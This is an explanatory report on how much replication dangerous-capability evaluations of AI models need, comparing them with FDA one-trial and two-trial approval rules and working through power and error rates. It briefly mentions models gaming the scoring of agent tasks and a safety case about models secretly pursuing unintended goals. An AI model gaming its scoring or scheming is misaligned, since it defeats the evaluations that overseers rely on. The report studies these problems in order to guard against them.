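# How Much Independent Replication a Dangerous-Capability Evaluation Needs Before It Drives Decisions

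## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and what they decide

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These tests usually cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out with little human help. Developers run them before releasing a new model and use the results to help decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what restrictions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who propose a standard for reporting such tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, call these tests a key component of the companies' own safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

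Much therefore depends on a new kind of measurement. Developers often base decisions on studies that nobody else has repeated, partly because repeating a study takes time and money. Some kinds of test need far more of both than others.

### Four kinds of test

Question sets, also called benchmarks, are the quickest evaluations to run. The model answers questions on topics such as how to rescue a failed virology experiment, and a second AI model marks the answers against an expert-written rubric. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Writing the questions is the expensive part. A retrospective on biology testing by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives estimated costs of $0.4 million for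 the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set on practical biology research. A score below expert level once helped to rule out danger, but models now score too high on many of these sets for that. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. A high score still doesn't show what a person could do with the model in a laboratory.

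In an agent task, the model gets tools and works toward a goal over many steps. A common form in cybersecurity is "capture the flag", where the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the routine for one large suite, in which the model attempts every task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing, and staff have to look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring.

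The cost of running agent tasks varies widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of $163 for one run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and roughly $800 to run one agent on eight benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives more than $2,200 for a single pass of a longer benchmark with the most expensive model. The Decoder reported that METR allowed up to $10,000 per run on one AI research task.

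In expert red-teaming, specialists test the model by following a set scenario step by step, or by starting from a broad goal and seeing how far the model can help them get. This tests the model in more depth than a question set, but less broadly. AISI's guidance allots one to two weeks to testing that includes some expert red-teaming and several weeks to full expert red-teaming, with the experts' time as the main expense. AISI notes that testers usually try each scenario only once, so a red-team finding often rests on a single attempt.

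Uplift studies are the slowest evaluations and come closest to the question that matters. They measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with a stated alternative, such as the internet alone. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group with the model or a group without it, then compare success rates. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, in which 153 people with minimal lab experience spent eight weeks on tasks related to building a virus from scratch. The trial cost $1.9 million and, by METR's account, took a team of four more than a year. Recruitment alone can be difficult. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes a study of a pre-release model across chemical, biological, radiological and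 nuclear weapons, for which researchers invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable red teams.

Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running.

### From score to decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said in advance that it will act. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons.

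*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes three stages that developers usually use to test a model against a threshold, though real assessments follow the order only loosely. Developers first compare the new model on benchmarks with an older model that they consider safe. If the new model is clearly stronger, they test whether it removes bottlenecks, the missing skills that hold attackers back. If no bottleneck remains, they simulate a large part of the attack, often with an uplift study. The first stage takes days and the second up to a couple of weeks. The third is so demanding that the Forum doubts it is feasible for every model and suggests running it periodically instead.

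The final decision is whether to release the model, and a release rests on the claim that the model is not dangerous or has adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published at their release in September, gives a recent example. Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and held the second judgment "with some uncertainty". It then released the model in two forms. Fable 5.1 went on general release with safeguards that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, went only to vetted users.

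That verdict drew on more than one score. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and several automated tests for biological risk alone, and somebody had to weigh the results against each other. When Claude Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic described its CB-2 call as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

An error in deciding whether a model crosses a capability threshold matters less when the developer adds safeguards anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model below CB-2, yet the company released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models. If the placement was wrong, ordinary users still face those safeguards. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, lacks this protection because anyone can remove the safeguards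 and the developer can't recall the copies.

A pause trigger is a finding that leads to a model being stopped or withdrawn, temporarily or permanently. For example, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. A trigger can also come from outside the company and after release, as with the recall of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

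### Who runs the tests

Developers run most dangerous-capability evaluations themselves. Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, with outside testers contributing. Most frontier developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and some also separate testers from decision-makers. This helps, but everyone involved still works for a company that wants to release the model.

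Government institutes such as AISI test models before and after release. They can draw on national-security expertise that companies lack, and they have no product to sell. But in 2024, AISI thought the science was too immature for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe.

Private evaluators make up the rest, and their access varies. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model to assess its ability to do AI research. It relied primarily on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and ran a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The agreement was unpaid. METR (2026) worked on the same terms when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Readers can therefore infer little from an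 outside evaluator's involvement alone about how much new evidence it gathered.

### False alarms, misses and the role of chance

An evaluation can wrongly classify a model as dangerous (a false alarm) or as not dangerous (a miss).

Chance alone can cause both, as an invented example shows. A developer recruits 100 novices and gives them a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure. Fifty are allowed to use only the internet, and 10 of them succeed. The other 50 can also use the model, and 20 of them succeed. The measured uplift is 20 percentage points.

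The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this wide, in either direction, if the model makes no difference. Here it is about 0.03. It is often misread as the probability that the model is harmless. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. If the model were useless, about one study in twenty would meet that threshold by chance. Only half of those would show the model helping rather than hindering, so the false-alarm rate is about one in forty.

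The 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true uplift. Researchers calculate it by a method that produces a range containing the true value in about 95 studies out of 100. In the example, the interval runs from about 2.5 to 37.5 percentage points, so the developer has fair evidence of some uplift but very little idea how much.

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. Suppose the model truly raises the success rate from 20% to 40%. A study with 50 people in each group would reach significance only about 59% of the time. In the other 41%, the developer would see no significant difference, and concluding from this that the model is safe would be a miss. Reaching 80% power, a common target, would take about 82 people per group. If the true uplift were 10 points, the study with 50 people per group would detect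 it only about one time in five.

Real trials have the same problem. In the Active Site trial, 5% of the novices with AI models completed all three core tasks, against 7% of those with the internet alone. Active Site points out that with about 76 people per group and so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. On one of those tasks, growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group. The full paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reports a p-value of 0.059 for that comparison. This is just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, but it does not prove that the models had no effect.

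Adding participants reduces the risk of missing an ability by chance, but not the risk of missing it through poor elicitation. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

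Computing budgets have a similar effect. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the model solved about 8% of the tasks in one cybersecurity suite only when it could use at least 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A tester with a smaller budget would have recorded those tasks as beyond the model's ability. Even the hardest available tasks may be too easy to show a model's limit. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not set an upper limit on its ability.

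### Three ways to repeat a study

People use "replication" for at least three different things, and the differences matter once a decision depends on one of them.

A re-analysis uses the original data. In the invented example, a second statistician would redo the calculation from the records of the same 100 novices. This can reveal an arithmetic error or a result that holds only under one way of handling dropouts, but it cannot show whether those 100 people were unrepresentative by chance.

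In a re-run, another party repeats the same test with the same materials. A second laboratory would recruit 100 new novices and give them the same instructions, tasks and marking scheme. If the first result was a fluke, a re-run will probably reveal it. But if the stand-in procedure was much easier than the dangerous one, the second test would have the same flaw, and agreement between the two results would not show that either was right.

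An independent replication tests the same claim with new data, gathered by a party that has no stake in the answer and uses its own staff and methods. That party might choose a different stand-in procedure, or spend a week teaching the novices to use the model well. If it still finds uplift, the finding no longer depends on one team's choices.

METR's six runs per task are none of these, because they reduce the effect of randomness in a model's behaviour within one study, and any flaw in the tasks affects all six. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 is harder to classify because it is mostly a review of the developer's own evidence, with a little new data. A full independent replication is often impossible without the developer's cooperation because, as McCaslin and colleagues note, even a detailed report may concern private versions of the model, the supporting software or the test.

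Repeating a question set takes days, but repeating the Active Site trial would take another eight weeks in the laboratory, by which time the models in it would be out of date. If every decision had to wait for an independent replication, few models would come out on schedule, and warnings about dangerous ones would be delayed too. If no decision had to wait, a single unlucky or badly designed study could lead a developer to release a dangerous model or withdraw a harmless one. US drug regulators long handled a similar problem with the two-trial rule, which by default required two sound trials before they approved a medicine. Developers and governments have no such default for acting on dangerous-capability evaluations. Which decisions may rest on one evaluation, and which need more?

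## Why drug regulators asked for two trials and now often accept one

For more than sixty years, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to decide how many successful studies a company needs before it can sell a new drug. It usually asked for two until February 2026, when two senior officials announced that one would normally be enough. The argument over that change covers much of what an AI evaluator needs to know about repeating studies, even though a drug company has to prove that its product has an effect and an AI developer usually has to argue that its product lacks one. Evaluators can also learn from the history of some drugs that doctors prescribed for years on the strength of a single trial, because later trials showed whether the first had been right.

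### The law behind the two-trial rule

In 1962, Congress began requiring companies to show that a drug is effective, in addition to showing that it is safe. The law required "substantial evidence", defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. It used the plural "investigations" but did not specify how many were needed. The FDA generally took it to mean at least two trials, "each convincing on its own", as it wrote in the draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2019).

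In an adequate and well-controlled trial, researchers compare patients who take the drug with a control group, usually people on a placebo or an existing treatment. They assign patients to groups in a way that limits bias and define the outcome and analysis clearly. This design separates the drug's effect from the placebo effect and from changes that would have happened anyway. A good trial can still show a benefit by chance or because of an unnoticed bias, so the FDA wanted a second one to guard against both.

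However, the rule allowed the same company to design, pay for and run both trials, and to use the same protocol for both. Many second trials were therefore closer to re-runs than to independent replications, and could repeat a mistake in the first trial's design.

The FDA sometimes accepted one large trial run at many hospitals instead. In 1997, Congress wrote a broader exception into law, allowing the agency to approve a drug on one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence" if it judged the combination sufficient. Two trials remained the default, and a company that wanted to run only one had to justify doing so.

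### What counts as confirmatory evidence

Confirmatory evidence is supporting evidence other than a second trial. The FDA described the options at length in a September 2023 draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness With One Adequate and Well-Controlled Clinical Investigation*. ECA Academy's *FDA issues draft Guidance on Confirmatory Evidence of Clinical Trials* lists them:

- trials of the same drug in a related disease
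- laboratory or clinical data on how the drug acts
- animal studies
- results for other drugs of the same class
- natural history, meaning the usual course of the disease without treatment
- real-world data, for example from patient registries
- results from patients who received the drug outside a trial before its approval

If a type of tumour never shrinks without treatment, its natural history can partly replace a control group. Results for related drugs make a positive trial less likely to be a fluke. If five drugs that block the same enzyme all prevent heart attacks, a sixth probably will too.

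AI evaluators have some equivalents of the supporting evidence that lets drug regulators accept one trial. If earlier models in a family gave novices measurable uplift, a positive result for a stronger successor is easier to believe. But AI researchers have no equivalent of pharmacology, and can't yet predict from a model's internal workings how much it will help someone in a laboratory.

Under the FDA's 2023 draft, the more persuasive a trial was, the less confirmatory evidence it might need.

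### One trial becomes the default

In an opinion article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced that the normal basis for approving new products would now be one sound pivotal trial (a main trial on which an approval rests) with confirmatory evidence. Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products.

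The law had allowed approvals based on one trial since 1997. The main change was therefore that the FDA's reviewers would have to justify asking for another trial, whereas previously a company had to persuade the FDA that one was enough, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

An opinion article doesn't bind the FDA. The consumer group Public Citizen asked in its newsletter, Worst Pills, Best Pills (2026), whether the new default was official policy or only the personal view of two officials, Prasad and Makary. News of Prasad's departure came in March, and Axios' *Marty Makary out as FDA chief* (2026) reported Makary's in May. In July, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*, the acting commissioner distanced the agency from some of Makary's other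 articles, on cell therapies and on treatments for very rare genetic diseases.

The one-trial default has fared better. In June 2026, the FDA published a heavily revised version of its 2019 draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*. It gives companies two ways to get approval with one trial. A company can supply strong confirmatory evidence, which the FDA generally expects to come from other controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Otherwise, its single trial has to be "highly persuasive". According to *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the agency expects such a trial to have, among other things, a clinically meaningful benefit, supportive results on secondary outcomes and across important groups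 of patients, and very little missing data. Information from early, smaller studies may be enough to confirm such a trial.

On paper, the June draft is stricter than the February article. Prasad and Makary listed mechanistic science and animal models alongside trial data as possible confirmatory evidence, without ranking them. In the draft, a good account of how a drug works doesn't normally count as strong confirmation, although the FDA may be more flexible for severe or rare diseases whose biology is well understood. The agency also removed a passage about one trial being the legal and scientific equivalent of two. The FDA explained in its notice announcing the draft that a company relying on one trial must always provide confirmatory evidence.

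The FDA also links the statistical standard to how likely the drug seemed to work before the trial. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the usual threshold may be too lenient for a single trial of a drug that seemed unlikely to work, and the FDA may relax it where prior knowledge is strong. The FDA may also doubt positive trials if another trial points to no effect and its confidence interval rules out a meaningful benefit, unless there is a clear explanation for the difference.

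The new guidance is not final. Public comments closed on 22 September, and *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a December 2026 trade column in Clinical Supply Leader, still refers to the guidance as a draft. The FDA's 1998 guidance stays in place until the agency finalises the new one.

### How often one trial was already enough

The two-trial rule had been weakening for a long time. Downing, Aminawung and colleagues (2014), in *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents, 2005–2012*, found that 37% of the uses for which the FDA approved new drugs in those years rested on a single pivotal trial. An analysis cited by BioPharma Dive put the figure at more than half of 49 new medicines by 2020. For 2024, BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* gives 66% of new molecular entities, and Arnold & Porter put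 2025 at roughly half. These counts use different definitions, so the differences between them mean little. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to new drugs and found that, from 2017, the most common number of studies per approval was one.

Reliance on single trials varies widely by disease. Single trials supported most cancer approvals. Kristen Hege, a former senior executive for cancer drug development at Bristol Myers Squibb, told BioSpace that she had not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s. Companies working on psychiatric, metabolic and immune diseases rarely had the option of running only one trial, so the new default could change most for them. Even in these fields, the consultant Steven Grossman expects the FDA to keep wanting two trials for common diseases.

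### The case for one trial and the replies to it

Prasad and Makary base their case mainly on progress in biology. If a company tests a substance that does nothing, requiring two successful trials cuts the chance of a false positive from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, because the company has to be lucky twice. They argue that this protection mattered most when biologists understood less. Companies now work hard to learn how a drug acts, and can check during a trial whether it reaches its target and produces the expected changes in the body. When all of these findings fit the trial result, Prasad and Makary see little need for a second trial.

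They give one example, the leukaemia drug imatinib, and no figures on how often a convincing mechanism leads to a drug that works. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, by the industry group BIO (2021), found that about 58% of drug programmes in the final phase of testing went on to an application for approval. Some of the others stopped for commercial or safety reasons, but almost all had a plausible mechanism and encouraging early results. Harpreet Singh, a former director of an FDA oncology division, warned against generalising from cancer. She told BioSpace that in diseases such as diabetes, where many more people would take the drug, even one large, well-run trial might not show all the drug's benefits and risks.

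They also argue that quality matters more than number. A company can reach the wrong conclusion "even with two, three, or four studies" if the control group gets outdated treatment or the company chooses its analysis after seeing the results. Two flawed trials may then give false assurance. With only one trial to review, they say, FDA staff could examine it more closely.

Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, accepted most of this. In Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026), he called the quality factors reasonable but added that many of the single heart disease trials he had worked on were large enough to essentially meet the statistical standard for two trials. The European Medicines Agency takes a similar position. According to Clinical Supply Leader, the agency has accepted single-trial applications since 2001 if the trial is "exceptionally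 compelling" and its statistical evidence is "considerably stronger than p<0.05". In September 2026, the agency's leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

Prasad and Makary are right that a second bad trial adds little, but it doesn't follow that one good trial is as informative as two. The FDA could require two good trials. Prasad and Makary also point out that, under the two-trial default, the agency approved many drugs that later proved unsafe or ineffective. But they don't compare failure rates for drugs approved with and without a second trial, which they would need to do to show that the second trial didn't help.

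Prasad and Makary's argument about cost is harder to dispute. They estimate that one pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and may take years. In *One and Done*, the law firm Gibson Dunn puts the cost of a second trial at $50 million to $500 million and the delay at two to four years. If the drug works, patients go without it during that delay. Prasad and Makary add that cheaper development would remove one of the industry's justifications for high prices. An industry expert who spoke anonymously to Al-Faruque doubted that prices would fall, and Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, noted that a single trial could also lead to faster rejection.

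They also wanted to end companies' confusion about when the FDA would accept one trial. Critics were harshest on this point. Pitts objected that "two guys wrote a two-page editorial" and asked whether they had consulted anybody inside or outside the agency. Singh said that companies needed certainty, and that the FDA shouldn't make policy "from a podium or from a manuscript". Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer centre for many years, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he left partly because of the one-trial policy and how the agency announced it. The June draft addresses part of this criticism, since it sets out criteria and went through public comment. It doesn't address Singh's point that the FDA had recently gone back on agreements with several companies, which makes it risky for a company to rely on one trial alone.

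Prasad and Makary say the FDA may still ask for more trials if a drug's mechanism is vague or nonspecific, if the trial measures a short-term, unstable or surrogate outcome, or if the trial has some other weakness. A surrogate is a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about, as blood pressure does for strokes.

Many dangerous-capability evaluations would fall under these exceptions. A harmless laboratory task is a surrogate for making a weapon, and a score on a question set is a more distant one. A general-purpose model can also help a novice in many ways, such as explaining, planning or spotting mistakes, so its "mechanism" is highly nonspecific. A developer who cited the FDA's new default to defend relying on a single uplift study would be overlooking the exceptions, which fit such a study better than the default does.

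### Accelerated approval and late confirmation

Since 1992, the FDA has offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company can get a drug to market faster by showing an effect on a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer survival. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients do benefit. This trial is different from "confirmatory evidence", which supports a single trial at the time of approval.

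Imatinib shows how well early approval can work. The FDA approved it for chronic myeloid leukaemia in 2001, based on blood and bone marrow results from three trials without control groups. *Hematologic and Cytogenetic Responses to Imatinib Mesylate in Chronic Myelogenous Leukemia* (Kantarjian, Sawyers and colleagues, 2002) describes the largest trial, in which doctors gave the drug to 532 patients for whom the standard treatment, interferon, had failed. Of the 454 with a confirmed diagnosis, 95% returned to normal blood counts. In 60%, the abnormal chromosome that marks the disease largely or completely disappeared from the bone marrow. Patients like these almost never recover this way on their own, so a control group would have added little.

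A randomised trial soon supported this. *Imatinib Compared with Interferon and Low-Dose Cytarabine for Newly Diagnosed Chronic-Phase Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* (O'Brien, Guilhot and colleagues, 2003) reports results from 1,106 patients. After 18 months, the abnormal chromosome was undetectable in an estimated 76% of the imatinib group and 15% of the other group. Prasad and Makary note that the benefit is even visible in national death rates. Few drugs have such a large effect or such a clear mechanism. Imatinib blocks the single abnormal protein that drives the disease. The FDA also had three trials, rather than one, when it approved the drug.

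*Prevention of Recurrent Preterm Delivery by 17 Alpha-Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate* (Meis, Klebanoff and colleagues, 2003) tested the active ingredient of Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 463 women who had previously given birth early. In the treated group, 36% gave birth before 37 weeks, against 55% on placebo. The difference was large and highly significant, but the placebo group did much worse than the researchers had expected, which made the drug look better. The FDA granted Makena accelerated approval in 2011, treating early birth as a surrogate for the baby's health.

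Blackwell, Gyamfi-Bannerman and colleagues (2020) report the confirmatory trial in *17-OHPC to Prevent Recurrent Preterm Birth in Singleton Gestations*. Among 1,708 women, 11.0% of those on the drug and 11.5% of those on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks. Serious newborn complications were about equally common in the two groups. The results came out in 2019, eight years after the drug, Makena, was approved. The manufacturer contested the FDA's proposal to withdraw it, and it stayed on the market until April 2023.

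The approval itself caused part of the delay. Once American doctors were recommending the drug, few pregnant women wanted to risk getting a placebo, so the researchers recruited more than three-quarters of the participants abroad. The manufacturer could then argue that the trial had failed because those women were at lower risk. An early decision can make it harder to gather the evidence needed to correct it.

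The FDA had two trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and their results conflicted. Biogen, the manufacturer, ran both with the same design and about 1,640 patients each, and stopped them in March 2019 when an interim analysis suggested they would fail. In the final results, published in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022), patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo in one trial and slightly more in the other.

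The FDA's outside advisers voted ten to none, with one member uncertain, against treating the positive trial as the main evidence. In June 2021, the agency nevertheless granted accelerated approval because the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. It gave Biogen until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial. In 2024, Biogen stopped selling the drug and ended that trial, citing its business priorities, so there were no confirmatory results to show which of the first two trials was right. If Biogen had run only the positive trial, the FDA would have seen a successful study of a drug with a plausible mechanism and had much less reason for doubt.

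Confirmatory trials often run late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials. In about a third of them, at least one trial had passed its planned completion date. A company that is already selling a drug has little to gain from a trial that could end its sales. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and by making it quicker to withdraw that approval.

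The confirmatory trials that do finish have mixed results. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs for more than five years. For 20 of them (43%), a confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, so in some cases it accepted another surrogate measure as confirmation.

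### Two regular approvals that did not hold up

Failures like Makena's also happen under regular approval. Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis, received regular approval in 2001 based on a trial that measured deaths directly. *Efficacy and Safety of Recombinant Human Activated Protein C for Severe Sepsis* (Bernard, Vincent and colleagues, 2001) reports the trial, in which 1,690 patients received the drug or a placebo. After 28 days, 24.7% of the treated patients had died, against 30.8% of the placebo group (p = 0.005). The mechanism was also plausible, since the drug is a version of a natural protein that limits clotting and inflammation and runs low in sepsis.

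There were reasons for caution even then. The researchers had changed the protocol partway through and stopped the trial early because the results looked so good. The FDA's advisers split ten to ten on approval, and the agency limited the drug to patients at high risk of death. European regulators later pressed for another trial. *Drotrecogin Alfa (Activated) in Adults with Septic Shock* (Ranieri, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reports that among its 1,697 patients, 26.4% of those on the drug and 24.2% of those on placebo died within 28 days. The manufacturer, Eli Lilly, withdrew Xigris in October 2011, almost ten years after approval. The drug also raised the risk of serious bleeding, so patients had been exposed to that risk for a benefit that did not appear in the second trial.

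Xigris is the most troubling of the five cases for supporters of a one-trial default. The original trial was large and randomised, it measured survival, and its p-value was a tenth of the usual threshold. A careful reviewer could see the trial's weaknesses but couldn't easily quantify them.

The evidence for Relyvrio was thinner from the start. *Trial of Sodium Phenylbutyrate–Taurursodiol for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Paganoni, Macklin and colleagues, 2020) tested the drug for 24 weeks in 137 people with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Those on the drug lost function somewhat more slowly, with a p-value of 0.03. The main supporting evidence from the company, Amylyx, was a longer follow-up of the same 137 people, in which those who had started on the drug lived longer. If healthier patients had been assigned to the drug by chance, both results would have been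 wrong.

The FDA approved Relyvrio for ALS in September 2022, when a larger trial was already under way. Patients with ALS usually live only a few years after diagnosis and had few other treatments, so many could not wait for the results. In March 2024, the drug's maker, Amylyx, announced that it had done no better than placebo in the larger trial, which followed 664 people for 48 weeks. Amylyx had said before the approval that it would withdraw the drug if the trial failed, and it did so within a month. Relyvrio had been on the market for about 18 months. Its first trial was much weaker than the one behind Xigris, but the mistake was corrected much sooner because the second trial was already recruiting at approval and the company had said in advance what it would do.

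### How single-trial drugs have fared overall

People remember these five drugs because something dramatic happened to them, so we can't use them to estimate how often a single trial misleads. Pease, Krumholz and colleagues (2017) come closer to an estimate in *Postapproval Studies of Drugs Initially Approved by the FDA on the Basis of Limited Evidence*. They identified all the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2005 to 2012 on a single pivotal trial, on surrogate outcomes, or on both. They then searched for every controlled study published since on the 123 uses approved this way.

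For 43 of the 123, they found none. Of the 33 uses the FDA approved on a single trial with a clinical outcome, such as survival or symptoms, six had at least one later double-blind randomised trial in which the drug proved superior on a clinical outcome. The same was true of two of the 41 uses approved on a single trial with a surrogate outcome.

For most of the other drugs, nobody had run a trial that could have confirmed or refuted the first one, often because a company with an approved drug had no reason to pay for it and doctors were reluctant to give patients a placebo. Pease and colleagues had no comparison group of drugs approved on two trials, so their study can't show how much protection the second trial gave. It does show that a regulator who accepts one study now and expects others to check it later will usually wait a long time, unless somebody is obliged to check it by a set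 date.

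## Choosing which mistake to guard against

A second drug trial helps protect patients from the approval of a drug that doesn't work. The company claims its drug has an effect, and the FDA assumes it has none until the trials show otherwise. An AI developer that wants to release a model usually makes the opposite kind of claim, that a dangerous ability is absent.

### The reversed burden of proof

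Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case, in which the developer argues that the model lacks a dangerous capability and therefore doesn't need heightened safeguards. DeepMind made such a case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, addressing the risk that the model might secretly pursue goals its developers never intended. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the best humans and a good understanding of its own situation to cause severe harm in this way. It used tests on stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini fell short. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, since replaced, also asked for evidence that dangerous capabilities were absent, and let the company release a model without stricter safeguards if its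 capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

For a release like this, the equivalent of the two-trial rule is to require two sound evaluations that both suggest the model is not dangerous. A developer could instead copy the drug rule literally and pause only after two evaluations have shown danger, but that would protect the developer and put everyone else at greater risk.

The invented uplift study from earlier, with 50 novices in each group, missed a real rise in the success rate from 20% to 40% about 41% of the time. If two independent studies of that size both had to find the danger before anyone paused, the developer would miss it 65% of the time. If the developer instead needed two clean results before release, it would miss the danger only 17% of the time. Requiring two studies to find danger does cut false alarms, from one in 40 to one in 1,600. Drug regulators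 wanted that protection against useless drugs, but here it mainly benefits the developer, which has a product to sell.

It is also harder to gather evidence that an effect is absent than evidence that it exists. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a test shows when it finds no harmful output. If a model produces something harmful once in 100 prompts, a 520-prompt test will almost certainly catch it. If the rate is one in 1,000, the same test will miss it 59% of the time. Two such tests with independent prompts would both miss it about 35% of the time.

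Stronger models make the problem worse. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that a crossing was difficult to rule out with confidence.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, conclude that uplift studies should "invert the usual priorities of behavioral science", because a miss is worse than a false alarm. They recommend 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. In the invented study, that would take about 134 people per group, compared with 82 for the usual 80%. They also want researchers who test many outcomes at once to apply the usual statistical corrections less strictly, because these reduce false alarms but can hide real risks. They would require a developer that claims safety to show that any uplift falls within limits set in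 advance, which a non-significant result doesn't do.

What a trial can detect depends largely on what counts as the smallest effect that matters. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase in performance as an example. The model in the invented study only doubles the novices' success rate, so a trial designed to detect a fivefold increase could easily miss that effect.

### When to act

How much priority to give to avoiding misses depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, C the harm from acting needlessly, for example by pausing a harmless model, and L the harm from failing to act on a dangerous one.

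If the developer acts, it pays C only when the model is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it doesn't act, the expected cost is p × L. Acting is cheaper when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L).

All that matters is how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other, so decision-makers only have to say how many needless pauses would be as bad as one miss. They don't have to put a dollar value on a pandemic.

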